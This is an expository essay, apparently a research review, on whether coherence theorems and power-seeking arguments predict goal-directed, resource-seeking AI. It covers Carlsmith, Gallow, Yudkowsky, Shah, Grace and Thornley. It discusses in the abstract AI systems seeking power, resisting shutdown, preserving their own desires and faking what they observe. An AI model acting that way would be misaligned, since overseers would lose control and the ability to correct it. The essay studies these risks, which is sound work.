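The example also shows that retargetability depends on skill. The learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can get it to fetch the sword. An algorithm that explores better can learn to pursue whatever it is rewarded for, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, this version of the power argument becomes more relevant as systems become more capable, whether or not they become more coherent.

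The 2022 results don't relax the assumption about counterfeit utility in the same way. In the Montezuma's Revenge example, the reward depends on what appears on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions favour leaving. If the agent had Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which can show it anything it likes, it could see any of those screens without moving, and counting them would no longer show that most reward functions favour leaving. The agent might still want to protect the box, as Ring and Orseau found for their reinforcement learner, but that is a separate argument. The counting argument works only if the agent can't fake what it sees, and it gives no reason to think the agent would refuse to fake it if it could.

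Turner and Tadepalli add in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, because training with a reward doesn't ensure that the resulting agent will try to maximize it. A trained agent could therefore be retargetable through its reward while pursuing a different goal.

### What a planner has to be like

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes the argument without theorems. Its six premises start with the claim that building a certain kind of AI system will be possible and affordable by 2070, and end with the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith first put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

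The systems he worries about have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real-world power, such as hacking or scientific research. They engage in agentic planning, which means they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, which means they can use those models to predict roughly what would happen if they gained more computing power or stopped people from switching them off.

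His example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove doesn't count. A system qualifies if its behaviour is close enough to such planning that an observer can predict it in those terms, even if nothing in the system looks like a list of objectives. A chess program such as AlphaZero meets this standard, but a thermostat doesn't.

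Carlsmith doesn't assume that a planner maximizes expected utility, keeps the same objectives in all circumstances, or can modify itself. So his argument doesn't need the rationality drive or its result. A system that couldn't change its own code could never act on the drive as Omohundro described it, but it could still meet Carlsmith's definition of a planner.

This seems right, at least for moderate inconsistency. Omohundro's driver, who keeps circling between three cities, has no consistent ranking of them. But he plans each leg, and on each one he has reason to want fuel and a working car and to avoid being stopped by the police. He even needs more fuel than a driver who is content to stop in one of the cities.

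But if the driver changed his mind at every junction, nobody could usefully predict his behaviour from his plans, and he would no longer be a planner in Carlsmith's sense. A system could be incoherent enough to be harmless for this reason, but it would probably be of little use to its owners.

Carlsmith's definition also leaves open whether a system would refuse counterfeit utility, because it doesn't require the system's plans to be about the external world. Both of Omohundro's chess robots could be agentic planners, whether their objectives refer to games or to a number in memory. Carlsmith has to show that a planner's objectives could lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended, and either kind of objective could fit that argument.

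### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow returns to maximizers to test Bostrom's list of convergent goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Sia values each complete way the world could turn out, and there is no reason to expect her to value any one more than another. She is ideally rational, so she always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow then asks whether some acts are more likely than others to be her best choice.

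If Sia has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more, he finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act is an average of the values of its possible results, and averaging brings extreme values closer to the middle. If all the values come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the spread in an act's expected utility is

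σ × √(Σ P(w)²), summed over the possible results w.

An act whose result is certain has a spread of σ, while an act with four equally likely results has a spread of σ/2. The act with the wider spread is more likely to be the best available option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

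His other two biases appear when Sia makes several choices in a row. She is more likely to choose acts that leave her more choices later, much as in Turner's graph. And in many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and changing her desires would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever prize she now prefers. So she compares the better of two outcomes with a third, in which she changes her desires and gets *a*. If the three values come from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two-thirds of the time.

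Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list: self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. An option that leaves more choices for later can also carry a greater risk of death. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Playing roulette opens up more possible plans, so her random desires are more likely to favour it.

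The result about cognitive enhancement is weak evidence against the rationality drive, although Bostrom discussed rationality under that heading. Gallow points out that a cleverer Sia might make choices that the present Sia can't foresee, which leaves more to chance. But Sia is already ideally rational and has no inconsistency to remove, so a fair test would start with an inconsistent agent.

Before his proofs, Gallow distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue, and that distinction is more useful here. He might achieve his ends better as a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Omohundro's theorem, if it worked, would show only that coherence is valuable to have. Whether an agent should pursue it depends on the drawbacks that Armstrong and colleagues pointed out.

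Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It appeared next to the counterfeit-utility drive in Omohundro's 2008 paper, but Gallow's result for desire preservation doesn't carry over to that drive. Suppose Sia can either win chess games or raise a win counter without winning. By Gallow's result for two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Omohundro's prediction covers only agents that want to win, and random desires give no reason to expect that an AI will be one of them.

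One of Gallow's examples also raises a problem for the idea that a system has nothing left to repair once it maximizes expected utility. Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday a predictor who is never wrong analysed her program and predicted whether she would hand over one paperclip today. If the predictor expected her to hand it over, she has already received 100. Sia is about to learn the prediction, but she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it.

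Once she knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip can gain her nothing, so she will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this, and she will end up with none. Gallow makes her an evidential decision theorist, who picks whichever act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen, so if she stays ignorant, she can treat her own choice as evidence about the prediction. Handing over one paperclip is a sign that she has received 100, so she does it. After subtracting that one and the 90 she gave up to stay ignorant, she is left with 9. She foresees both outcomes, so she gives up the 90.

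Sia's preferences are consistent, since she always prefers more paperclips, and she maximizes expected utility at each step. Yet if she could bind herself in advance to hand over one paperclip whatever she learned, she would have 99 paperclips instead of 9. A self-modifying system in her position would have a good reason to rewrite itself, even though its preferences were already consistent.

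## 2018–2021: do coherence arguments predict goal-directed AI?

Arguments from power mostly don't need the rationality drive, but a different version of the idea appeared in these years. Omohundro had predicted that a machine would make itself a coherent utility maximizer, whereas the newer argument is about how any sufficiently capable agent will look to outside observers.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, asks why anyone should expect an AI to maximize expected utility, since a machine has no reason to care which formalism academics like. He argues that if an agent never follows a dominated strategy, an observer can describe it as having consistent preferences. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does strictly better by the agent's own standards. For example, giving up a pear and then paying three dollars to get it back is dominated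 by keeping the pear.

### A price for a life

His main example is Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money at all. His options include these:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver transplant for a five-year-old | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
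| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines, each of which would save three people. The transplant makes sense only if he would pay at least $1 million to save a life, and turning down the machines makes sense only if he wouldn't pay even $33,000 for one. No single value per life fits both decisions, and as a result he has saved one person with money that could have saved 30.

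If Robert does save as many lives as his budget allows, an observer can find a price per life that fits his choices. If that price is $500,000, he takes the options that cost less than that per life and refuses those that cost more. (The fit is only rough when options are large, because he may not have enough money left for a good one.) Robert need not have a price in mind, and more than one may fit. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit equally well. He might even be offended by the idea of a price. In the experiment behind this example, most subjects were angry at Robert for considering the question at all.

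The argument also applies to an agent that wants several things. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. She has lost three apples and gained nothing, so she is worse off no matter how much she values oranges.

### Many theorems, one structure

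Yudkowsky argues for probabilities in the same way. An agent whose probabilities for rain and no rain add up to more than 1 can lose to a Dutch book, like the one with the two rain tickets. If they add up to only 0.9, it will refuse to swap one apple for an offer of 1.1 apples whether or not it rains, because it values that offer at 0.99 apples. An agent can avoid both mistakes only if its probabilities add up to 1.

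A longer version covers conditional probability. Suppose an agent will buy or sell three kinds of ticket, each paying $1 if it wins. It sets a price of 60 cents for a ticket on rain, 70 cents for a ticket on a match being cancelled if it rains (refunded if it stays dry), and 20 cents for a ticket on both rain and a cancelled match. The first two prices imply that the third should be 42 cents (0.6 × 0.7). A trader sells the agent ten tickets of each of the first two kinds and buys ten of the third from it.

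| What happens | Trader's gain on rain | On cancelled if rain | On both together | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rain | +$6 | $0 | −$2 | +$4 |
| Rain, match played | −$4 | +$7 | −$2 | +$1 |
| Rain, match cancelled | −$4 | −$3 | +$8 | +$1 |

The trader profits in every case, so the agent loses in every case.

Yudkowsky also builds a money pump for a version of Allais's choices. A switch selects between $1 million for certain (A) and a 90% chance of $5 million (B), but a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets to play. Before the toss, the options amount to a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Many people prefer the second, so an agent like them pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If it wins the toss, it now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. It has then paid two pennies for the option it would have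 had by leaving the switch alone. An agent with foresight could avoid both payments, but only by giving up the gamble it preferred before the toss.

Yudkowsky admits that these arguments are informal and says he knows fewer than 5% of the relevant theorems. His case rests partly on the number of theorems. One is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. As Yudkowsky summarizes it, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior probabilities or is strictly dominated by a strategy that does. He compares the theorems to spotlights all shining on the same structure, and says no rival to expected utility has nearly as many.

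This is a good reason to think expected utility is more than an academic habit. But if all the theorems share an assumption, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. Each example above starts with an agent that wants more of something, whether lives, apples or money. Cox's theorem, which he also mentions, is about degrees of belief and doesn't bear on whether an agent wants anything.

### What the new argument no longer needs

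Omohundro's chess robot had to find its own inconsistencies and rewrite itself to remove them. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the agent not visibly waste what it wants, which a designer, a training process or natural selection could have brought about without the agent modifying itself.

It also doesn't require perfect coherence, which would usually take too much computation. If a powerful machine goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, people won't notice the circles either. This also answers much of Bostrom's earlier doubt that harmless incoherence is worth removing, since an inconsistency that never harms the agent causes no visible waste.

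The new prediction is weaker, so it is easier to defend. Omohundro expected an AI to write down a utility function and act on it, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that, by default and barring special cases, a sufficiently advanced AI will look at least approximately like an expected-utility maximizer. Whether this makes the AI dangerous depends on how such a maximizer can behave.

### The robot that only twitches

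The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks it can look like anything. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that people shouldn't expect to catch a superintelligent agent being incoherent. He denies that this makes the agent goal-directed, meaning roughly that its behaviour seems aimed at some result. His proof is a utility function that any agent maximizes:

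U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 if it would not.

A robot that does nothing but twitch can be a perfect utility maximizer. Each second it moves its left or right arm, and its program for the first three seconds is left, left, right, whatever happens around it. One utility function gives a point for each movement that matches the program. Of the eight possible sequences, the one the robot produces scores 3, the maximum, while left, right, right scores 2 and right, right, left scores 0. A simpler function, which the robot also maximizes, gives 1 to the complete history it produces and 0 to every other history.

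A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might look for spare batteries and resist being switched off. This robot has no such goal. Under the function above, it would lose a point for every second it spent fetching a battery, and if its battery runs flat, it gets the maximum score for lying still. A trader can't exploit it, because it ignores every offer.

The same trick makes the agent with circular fruit preferences coherent, by giving the highest utility to the history in which it pays three dollars and gets its original pear back. People sometimes have preferences like this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip.

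The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule any of this out. Shah considers an observer who knows exactly what an agent will do in a world without chance, so the axioms about lotteries, which are most of them, place no constraint on the agent. The only remaining requirement is that the agent's preferences be transitive, and the observer can always satisfy it by ranking what the agent does above what it doesn't do.

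Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but the coherence argument was supposed to work without relying on facts about what people would build. He expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down is probably fairly simple.

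His objection also applies to the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a small error might only mean giving 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The warning is much more plausible when the error is about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, but that version of the warning already assumes an agent with a goal.

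As Shah points out, his objection largely doesn't apply to Omohundro's argument, which starts with a system that has goals and derives expected-utility maximization. The objection does seem decisive against attempts to derive goals from intelligence. Coherence arguments don't support the predicted drive to avoid counterfeit utility either. Shah treats wireheading as a problem with agents that maximize reward, and such an agent can be perfectly coherent.

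### Excluding the robot

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that preferences shouldn't be about whole histories. If utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, no utility function can represent the circular preferences about fruit. Yudkowsky's examples seem to assume preferences about such states.

But this restriction excludes some ordinary goals. A pianist who wants to play a piece from beginning to end wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. The restriction would also exclude Dewey's remedy for the delusion box, which uses the agent's history to tell a real success from a faked one. And no agent returns to exactly the same state, since it is older and remembers the trades, so the states have to be coarse enough to ignore such details. Even then, an agent that is indifferent between all states can twitch constantly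 and still be coherent.

So this reply adds the premise that an AI will care about results, in roughly the categories people use. The premise is plausible for a machine that people build to be useful. If its developers train it by grading results, going round in circles will lower its grade, so training will tend to remove any preference for doing so. But the evidence for the premise comes from how people build AI, not from the theorems.

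A different reply is based on how an agent uses resources. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, whereas Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem derive them from the agent's choices or strategies. Defenders summarize such results by saying that an agent either acts as if it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities, or wastes resources. An observer can infer the agent's preferences from what it spends. For example, if it pays to exchange a pear for a plum, the observer can infer that it prefers the plum.

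If battery charge counts as a resource, the twitching robot no longer qualifies as a maximizer, because it could have ended up in the same place with more charge by lying still. The theorems then rule out some behavior, and they might even apply to a bacterium that has to use its energy efficiently. This adds the premise that the agent prefers to have more of some resource, if only to exchange it for something else, as Robert does with money. Shah's utility function violates this premise because it can reward the robot for using up its charge exactly as it does.

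The premise seems likely to hold for an AI with large effects on the world, because almost any ambitious goal requires resources. But this reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, so someone who uses it to argue from the theorems to a goal-directed AI can't then cite that conclusion as independent evidence that the AI will seek resources.

The resource theorems also have gaps. They support having consistent probabilities at one moment better than they support any rule for updating those probabilities. And an idealized financial market wastes nothing, but in general no single utility function describes it. This problem came up again in the later dispute over completeness.

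Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses the point. His test for goal-directedness is whether treating a system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. Most people would predict a chess program better by asking how they would try to win than by working through its code by hand. But a short program that prints "twitch" again and again predicts the robot as well as one that models the whole world and then looks up which twitch has the highest utility, so the robot is not goal-directed by this test.

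Carlsmith later used a similar test for planning. The new premise is that people will best predict most systems more intelligent than themselves by treating them as maximizers, or something close. Fernandez leaves the argument for this premise to another post. In a reply, Shah objects that many people's best model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. A defender can answer that mice have goals too, and that the danger depends on how good a system is at achieving its goals. A more practical weakness is that one would need to know a good deal about how a future AI will behave to tell whether the test applies to it.

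### Pressure instead of proof

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes two objections to Shah's argument. The first is that he asks what coherence logically implies, when the important question is what it makes more likely. Coherence can be consistent with every possible behaviour and still make some behaviours much more common than others.

The other is that an agent whose behaviour looks coherent may have preferences that conflict. She gives the example of two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Likewise, a robot on the floor might be twitching because its preferences conflict. Shah's utility function describes its movements perfectly, but if the robot can notice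 the conflict and change itself, it may stop twitching.

In a more realistic example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes and has more restricted hours than the $5 one. An observer could explain these choices by saying that the program likes accepting offers. But if it actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs those two goals differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

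This brings back Omohundro's drive as a matter of degree. Grace describes three ways the pressure could act: an agent may reform itself, its makers may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page of which she is the primary author, gives conditions under which an agent would reform itself without outside help:

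- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent. (It might instead conclude that losing money is good, because it liked each of the trades.)
- It is able to change its own preferences.

All of this also assumes that the agent already has something like preferences, which its choices can frustrate. That is much weaker than assuming a coherent agent, but it isn't trivial. Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference rather than a tendency to behave in a certain way. If an observer can identify preferences only from behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. This problem doesn't arise with the cars, because each contains two people who can say what they want. Distinguishing an AI's preferences from its tendencies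 would require some knowledge of its internal workings.

Grace also expects greater coherence to make most agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a wish for one exact sequence of purchases, or for something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. It would be much the same agent but less wasteful. Similarly, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans wastes effort undoing each one's work, and would get further in some direction if it kept any one of them.

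This is plausible for small conflicts like the one about the balls. The couple in the second car is a harder case, because they could settle their argument by choosing either the mountain or the sea, and consistency doesn't determine which. An odd preference can also be coherent. An agent that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, if she refuses to trade thirteen blue balls for a red one and then finds that the agent traded fifteen on a Tuesday.

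Human behavior suggests that the pressure can be weak, since people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But Grace points out that computers have quickly learned to do things that took human evolution just as long. She adds that the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is for an agent to change, so an AI that could easily edit its own preferences might respond much faster than people have. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure on any AI with preferences of the right kind, but that for all anyone knows it may often be too weak to matter.

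## 2022–2026: the dispute over incomplete preferences

Shah and Grace drew different conclusions from coherence theorems, but both started from the usual summary, that an agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy unless an observer can describe it as maximizing expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts online as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves this. He mainly challenges completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

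### What the theorems establish

Thornley went through the results that writers on AI usually cite.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | an observer can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | dominated strategies |
| Savage | much the same, but the agent's probabilities also come from its preferences | dominated strategies |
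| Dutch book arguments | bets can guarantee an agent a loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it updates them by a non-standard rule | preferences |
| Cox | degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class | a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive |

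The complete class theorem comes closest to the usual summary. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 if dry. Suppose a third option, a thin poncho, is worth 2 in rain and 6 if dry. Neither of the other options beats the poncho in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin between them does, averaging 2.5 in rain and 7.5 if dry. Choosing the poncho is therefore a dominated strategy. Consistent with the theorem, no probability of rain makes the poncho the best choice, because it beats taking the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 25% and beats leaving the umbrella only if the chance is above 67%.

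The proof treats every policy as a list of numbers like these, one for each state of the world. A person with no settled view of how staying dry compares with having free hands has no such numbers to give, so the theorem can't show whether her choices are wasteful.

Thornley traces the mistaken summary to Omohundro's 2007 paper, where Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley finds two errors in the proof. First, Omohundro ignores completeness, and so treats the absence of circles as transitivity. An agent could prefer a plum to a pear and a pear to a fig, yet have no preference between the plum and the fig. Its preferences would contain no circle, but they wouldn't be transitive. Second, Omohundro ignores continuity. He presents his argument about choices with known probabilities as a simpler version of Green's 1987 argument, but Green had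 assumed every axiom except independence, including continuity.

Decision theorists had long doubted completeness. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage himself among those who denied that rationality requires it. Thornley added the question of what follows for AI.

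### Preferential gaps

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved. Indifference doesn't survive such a change. Most people are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, and an extra dollar in one pot would settle their choice. A woman who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might also be indifferent, but if adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle her choice, she has a preferential gap.

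Her attitude can't be indifference. If she were indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg with a dollar, she would have to be indifferent between the egg and the egg with a dollar. But she would rather have the dollar.

Omohundro's remark that a system has to make a choice doesn't rule out gaps in its preferences, because the system could toss a coin whether it was indifferent between two options or had a preference gap between them. To tell the difference, an observer would have to watch what the system does when one of the options improves slightly.

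### A money pump for completeness

Gustafsson discusses in his book a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested for people with gaps in their preferences. In a version with the same objects, the woman owns the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both. She has no preference, so she might accept. He then offers to return the egg, but not the dollar, for the album. Again she has no preference and might accept, which would leave her with the egg but without the dollar, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

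This pump doesn't force her to lose anything, because she could refuse either trade without going against her preferences. Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, she can't accept the egg alone once she has given up the egg and the dollar, so she keeps the album.

The rule never makes her act against a preference if she plans ahead. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she prefers A to B. This would force her to act against a preference only if she also preferred B to C. But then she would prefer A to C as well, so both remaining options would be worse than A. If she had planned ahead, she would have taken A.

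The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested a different rule in *Why Subagents?*: trade only for something strictly better than what you have. This also defeats Chang's pump, but it can miss a gain that takes two trades to reach. If the woman has only the egg, and the trader offers her the album for the egg and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, she refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

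Thornley points out this flaw and claims that his own rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. Taken literally, though, his rule doesn't make her accept the first swap either, because by keeping the egg she hasn't yet turned down anything better. She also has to compare whole plans before she starts and reject any plan that is worse than another. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) contains theorems about how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies.

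### What the rule assumes

Thornley's proof that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will face, and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Rejecting completeness also weakens the case for transitivity, independence and continuity, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms all assume completeness. One commenter on the post considered an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C. If it takes C, it will pay a penny to get B and another to get A, ending up with A but two pennies poorer. An agent that foresees this will take A at the start, and would even pay a penny to do so, since losing one penny is better than losing two. In effect, it pays to avoid being offered more trades. Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, though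 he noted that the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it had.

The assumption of foresight matters more for predictions about AI. An agent in the real world will face offers it didn't expect, and Thornley later said he had become less convinced that the assumption was reasonable for this purpose. He also points out that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises. An agent that turns down $10 because it expects an offer of $11 will be worse off if the offer turns out to be $9.

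Thornley also had to change the rule to handle uncertainty. Suppose an agent turns down $100 because it prefers a lottery ticket, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers it a free $90. The original rule forbids it to accept, because $90 is worse than the $100 it turned down. Thornley agreed that this was a problem and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since the earlier choice.

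The rule also requires the agent to remember past options. This probably takes few resources for a computer, and an agent that can't remember what it turned down will make other serious mistakes.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson has a second money pump, in which the agent's preferences are supposed to force it to lose. It relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has passed up.

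By this principle, the woman with the album does nothing irrational when she swaps it for the egg, because she has no preference between them. But the two trades together leave her a dollar poorer, so Gustafsson counts the sequence as irrational. He also holds that any irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the first trade must be irrational. So she should never move from an option to a later choice that includes a worse version of it, unless the later choice also includes something she prefers. Gustafsson uses this precaution to build a pump that she can't escape by choosing differently at the end.

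One commenter on Thornley's post found the precaution implausible. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas. She can take a banana now, or choose later between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The precaution requires her to take the banana now. But she could wait and take the apple, which she doesn't consider worse than the banana.

Separability has some appeal as a principle of rationality, since options that are gone for good can seem irrelevant to what one should do next. But as Thornley points out, the argument about AI depends on a prediction that advanced systems will ignore the options they passed up. A system that follows his rule would be a counterexample, and it would have a good reason to follow the rule, because the rule keeps it from losing money.

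Adam Bales, another philosopher, also rejected this inference. His paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* argues that an AI can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximizes expected utility. He thinks understanding how the argument fails is still useful for modelling advanced AI.

### The replies

Some of the dispute was about the term "coherence theorem". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the theorems Thornley lists are plainly about coherence. By Thornley's reasoning, he argued, one could also deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that people may use the term however they like, but the premise in the argument about AI is still false.

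Shah's reply was more substantive. Thornley answered it more than a year after the original post, writing that they agree that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must act like an expected-utility maximizer or risk following a dominated strategy. Shah considers it harmless to leave out the condition that the preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley disagrees, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

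Thornley seems right about this if the question is whether an AI will become coherent. But the omission matters little for an AI whose preferences are already complete.

Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing proof. He wrote that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would presumably not object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule does object to the one swap that would complete the pump. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent without being dominated, and compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can want many things and steer the world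 with any degree of power.

Habryka had also asked for an example of a capable and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested a system that would need too much computation to compare every pair of options, and one that learns its values from people and copies their gaps. These are plausible cases, though the gaps in the first might shrink as more computation becomes available. A different commenter thought that an advanced AI would think about the egg and the album until it learned which was worth more, at least if the stakes were high. More thought would probably fill many gaps, but if two options differ in ways that the agent has no basis for comparing, it is unclear what the agent would discover by thinking longer.

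Charlie Steiner objected that an agent following the rule has to stay consistent with its past choices, so the longer it runs, the more it will look from outside like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley agreed that it would look that way after a wide enough variety of choices, but said this might take a very long time or never happen. An agent that has chosen the egg over the album must avoid anything worse than the album, but it can still lack a preference between the egg and a slightly better album.

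### Pressure to fill the gaps

Yudkowsky's best point was that an agent can follow a dominated strategy by passing up free money, even if nobody takes money from it. Wentworth and David Lorell make a related argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and argue that the members have reason to make agreements in advance.

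Suppose one member wants apples, the other wants oranges, and they start with five of each. A trader will offer them either three oranges for one apple or three apples for one orange, with equal probability.

| Policy | If the trader wants an apple | If the trader wants an orange | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each member vetoes any loss | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 5 apples, 5 oranges |
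| Accept either offer | 4 apples, 8 oranges | 8 apples, 4 oranges | 6 apples, 6 oranges |

Both members do better on average if they agree beforehand to accept either offer. They then act as if they had a rate of exchange between apples and oranges, which narrows the gap in their preferences. This happens without anyone exploiting them. An agent that can modify itself could make such agreements permanent, which would be a form of the rationality drive.

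This is a better argument for completeness than the money pumps, but it gives the members a reason to complete their preferences only while they can gain by doing so. If the trader offered one orange for one apple, or the reverse, an agreement to accept either would leave both averages at five, so the members could keep their preferences as they were. Many different rates of exchange would also have led them to accept the original offers, and the example gives no reason to choose any particular one.

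One commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it picked a utility function at random at the start of each game and maximized it until the end. Thornley said that this roughly matches an existing theorem. Such an agent would look coherent in any one game, even if no single utility function fit its choices across many games.

The argument from agreements also depends on comparing averages, which is more controversial when preferences are incomplete. Suppose an agent prefers one basket to another only if it has more apples and more oranges. It can have one apple and one orange for certain, or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. The coin toss gives 1.5 of each on average, so an agent that goes by averages prefers it. But the agent prefers neither possible result to the certain basket, because each result lacks one of the fruits. *Incompleteness,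 Independence, and Negative Dominance* generalizes this conflict. Negative dominance requires that whenever an agent prefers one gamble to another, it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, negative dominance is incompatible with independence. An agent that keeps negative dominance and gives up independence could reasonably refuse some of the agreements that Wentworth and Lorell recommend.

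### How much rests on coherence now

Thornley concedes more than his title suggests. He accepts that AI systems trained in the standard way may end up describable as expected-utility maximizers, for reasons other than coherence arguments, and that agents which aren't maximizers can still be dangerous. A commenter suggested that anyone who builds the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, will probably get something very close to a maximizer, and Thornley replied that this could well be right. He mainly wants to refute the idea that a powerful agent which starts out with incomplete preferences will later turn itself into a maximizer, which is very close to Omohundro's original prediction.

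Yudkowsky has not abandoned the theorems, but his case for dangerous AI doesn't need them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that training a machine to succeed at difficult tasks will produce one that behaves as if it wants things, because wanting things is an effective way to get things done. This argument is about what training selects for, and it doesn't require the machine to rank every pair of outcomes. A machine could persistently pursue a cure for a disease without ranking the egg against the album.

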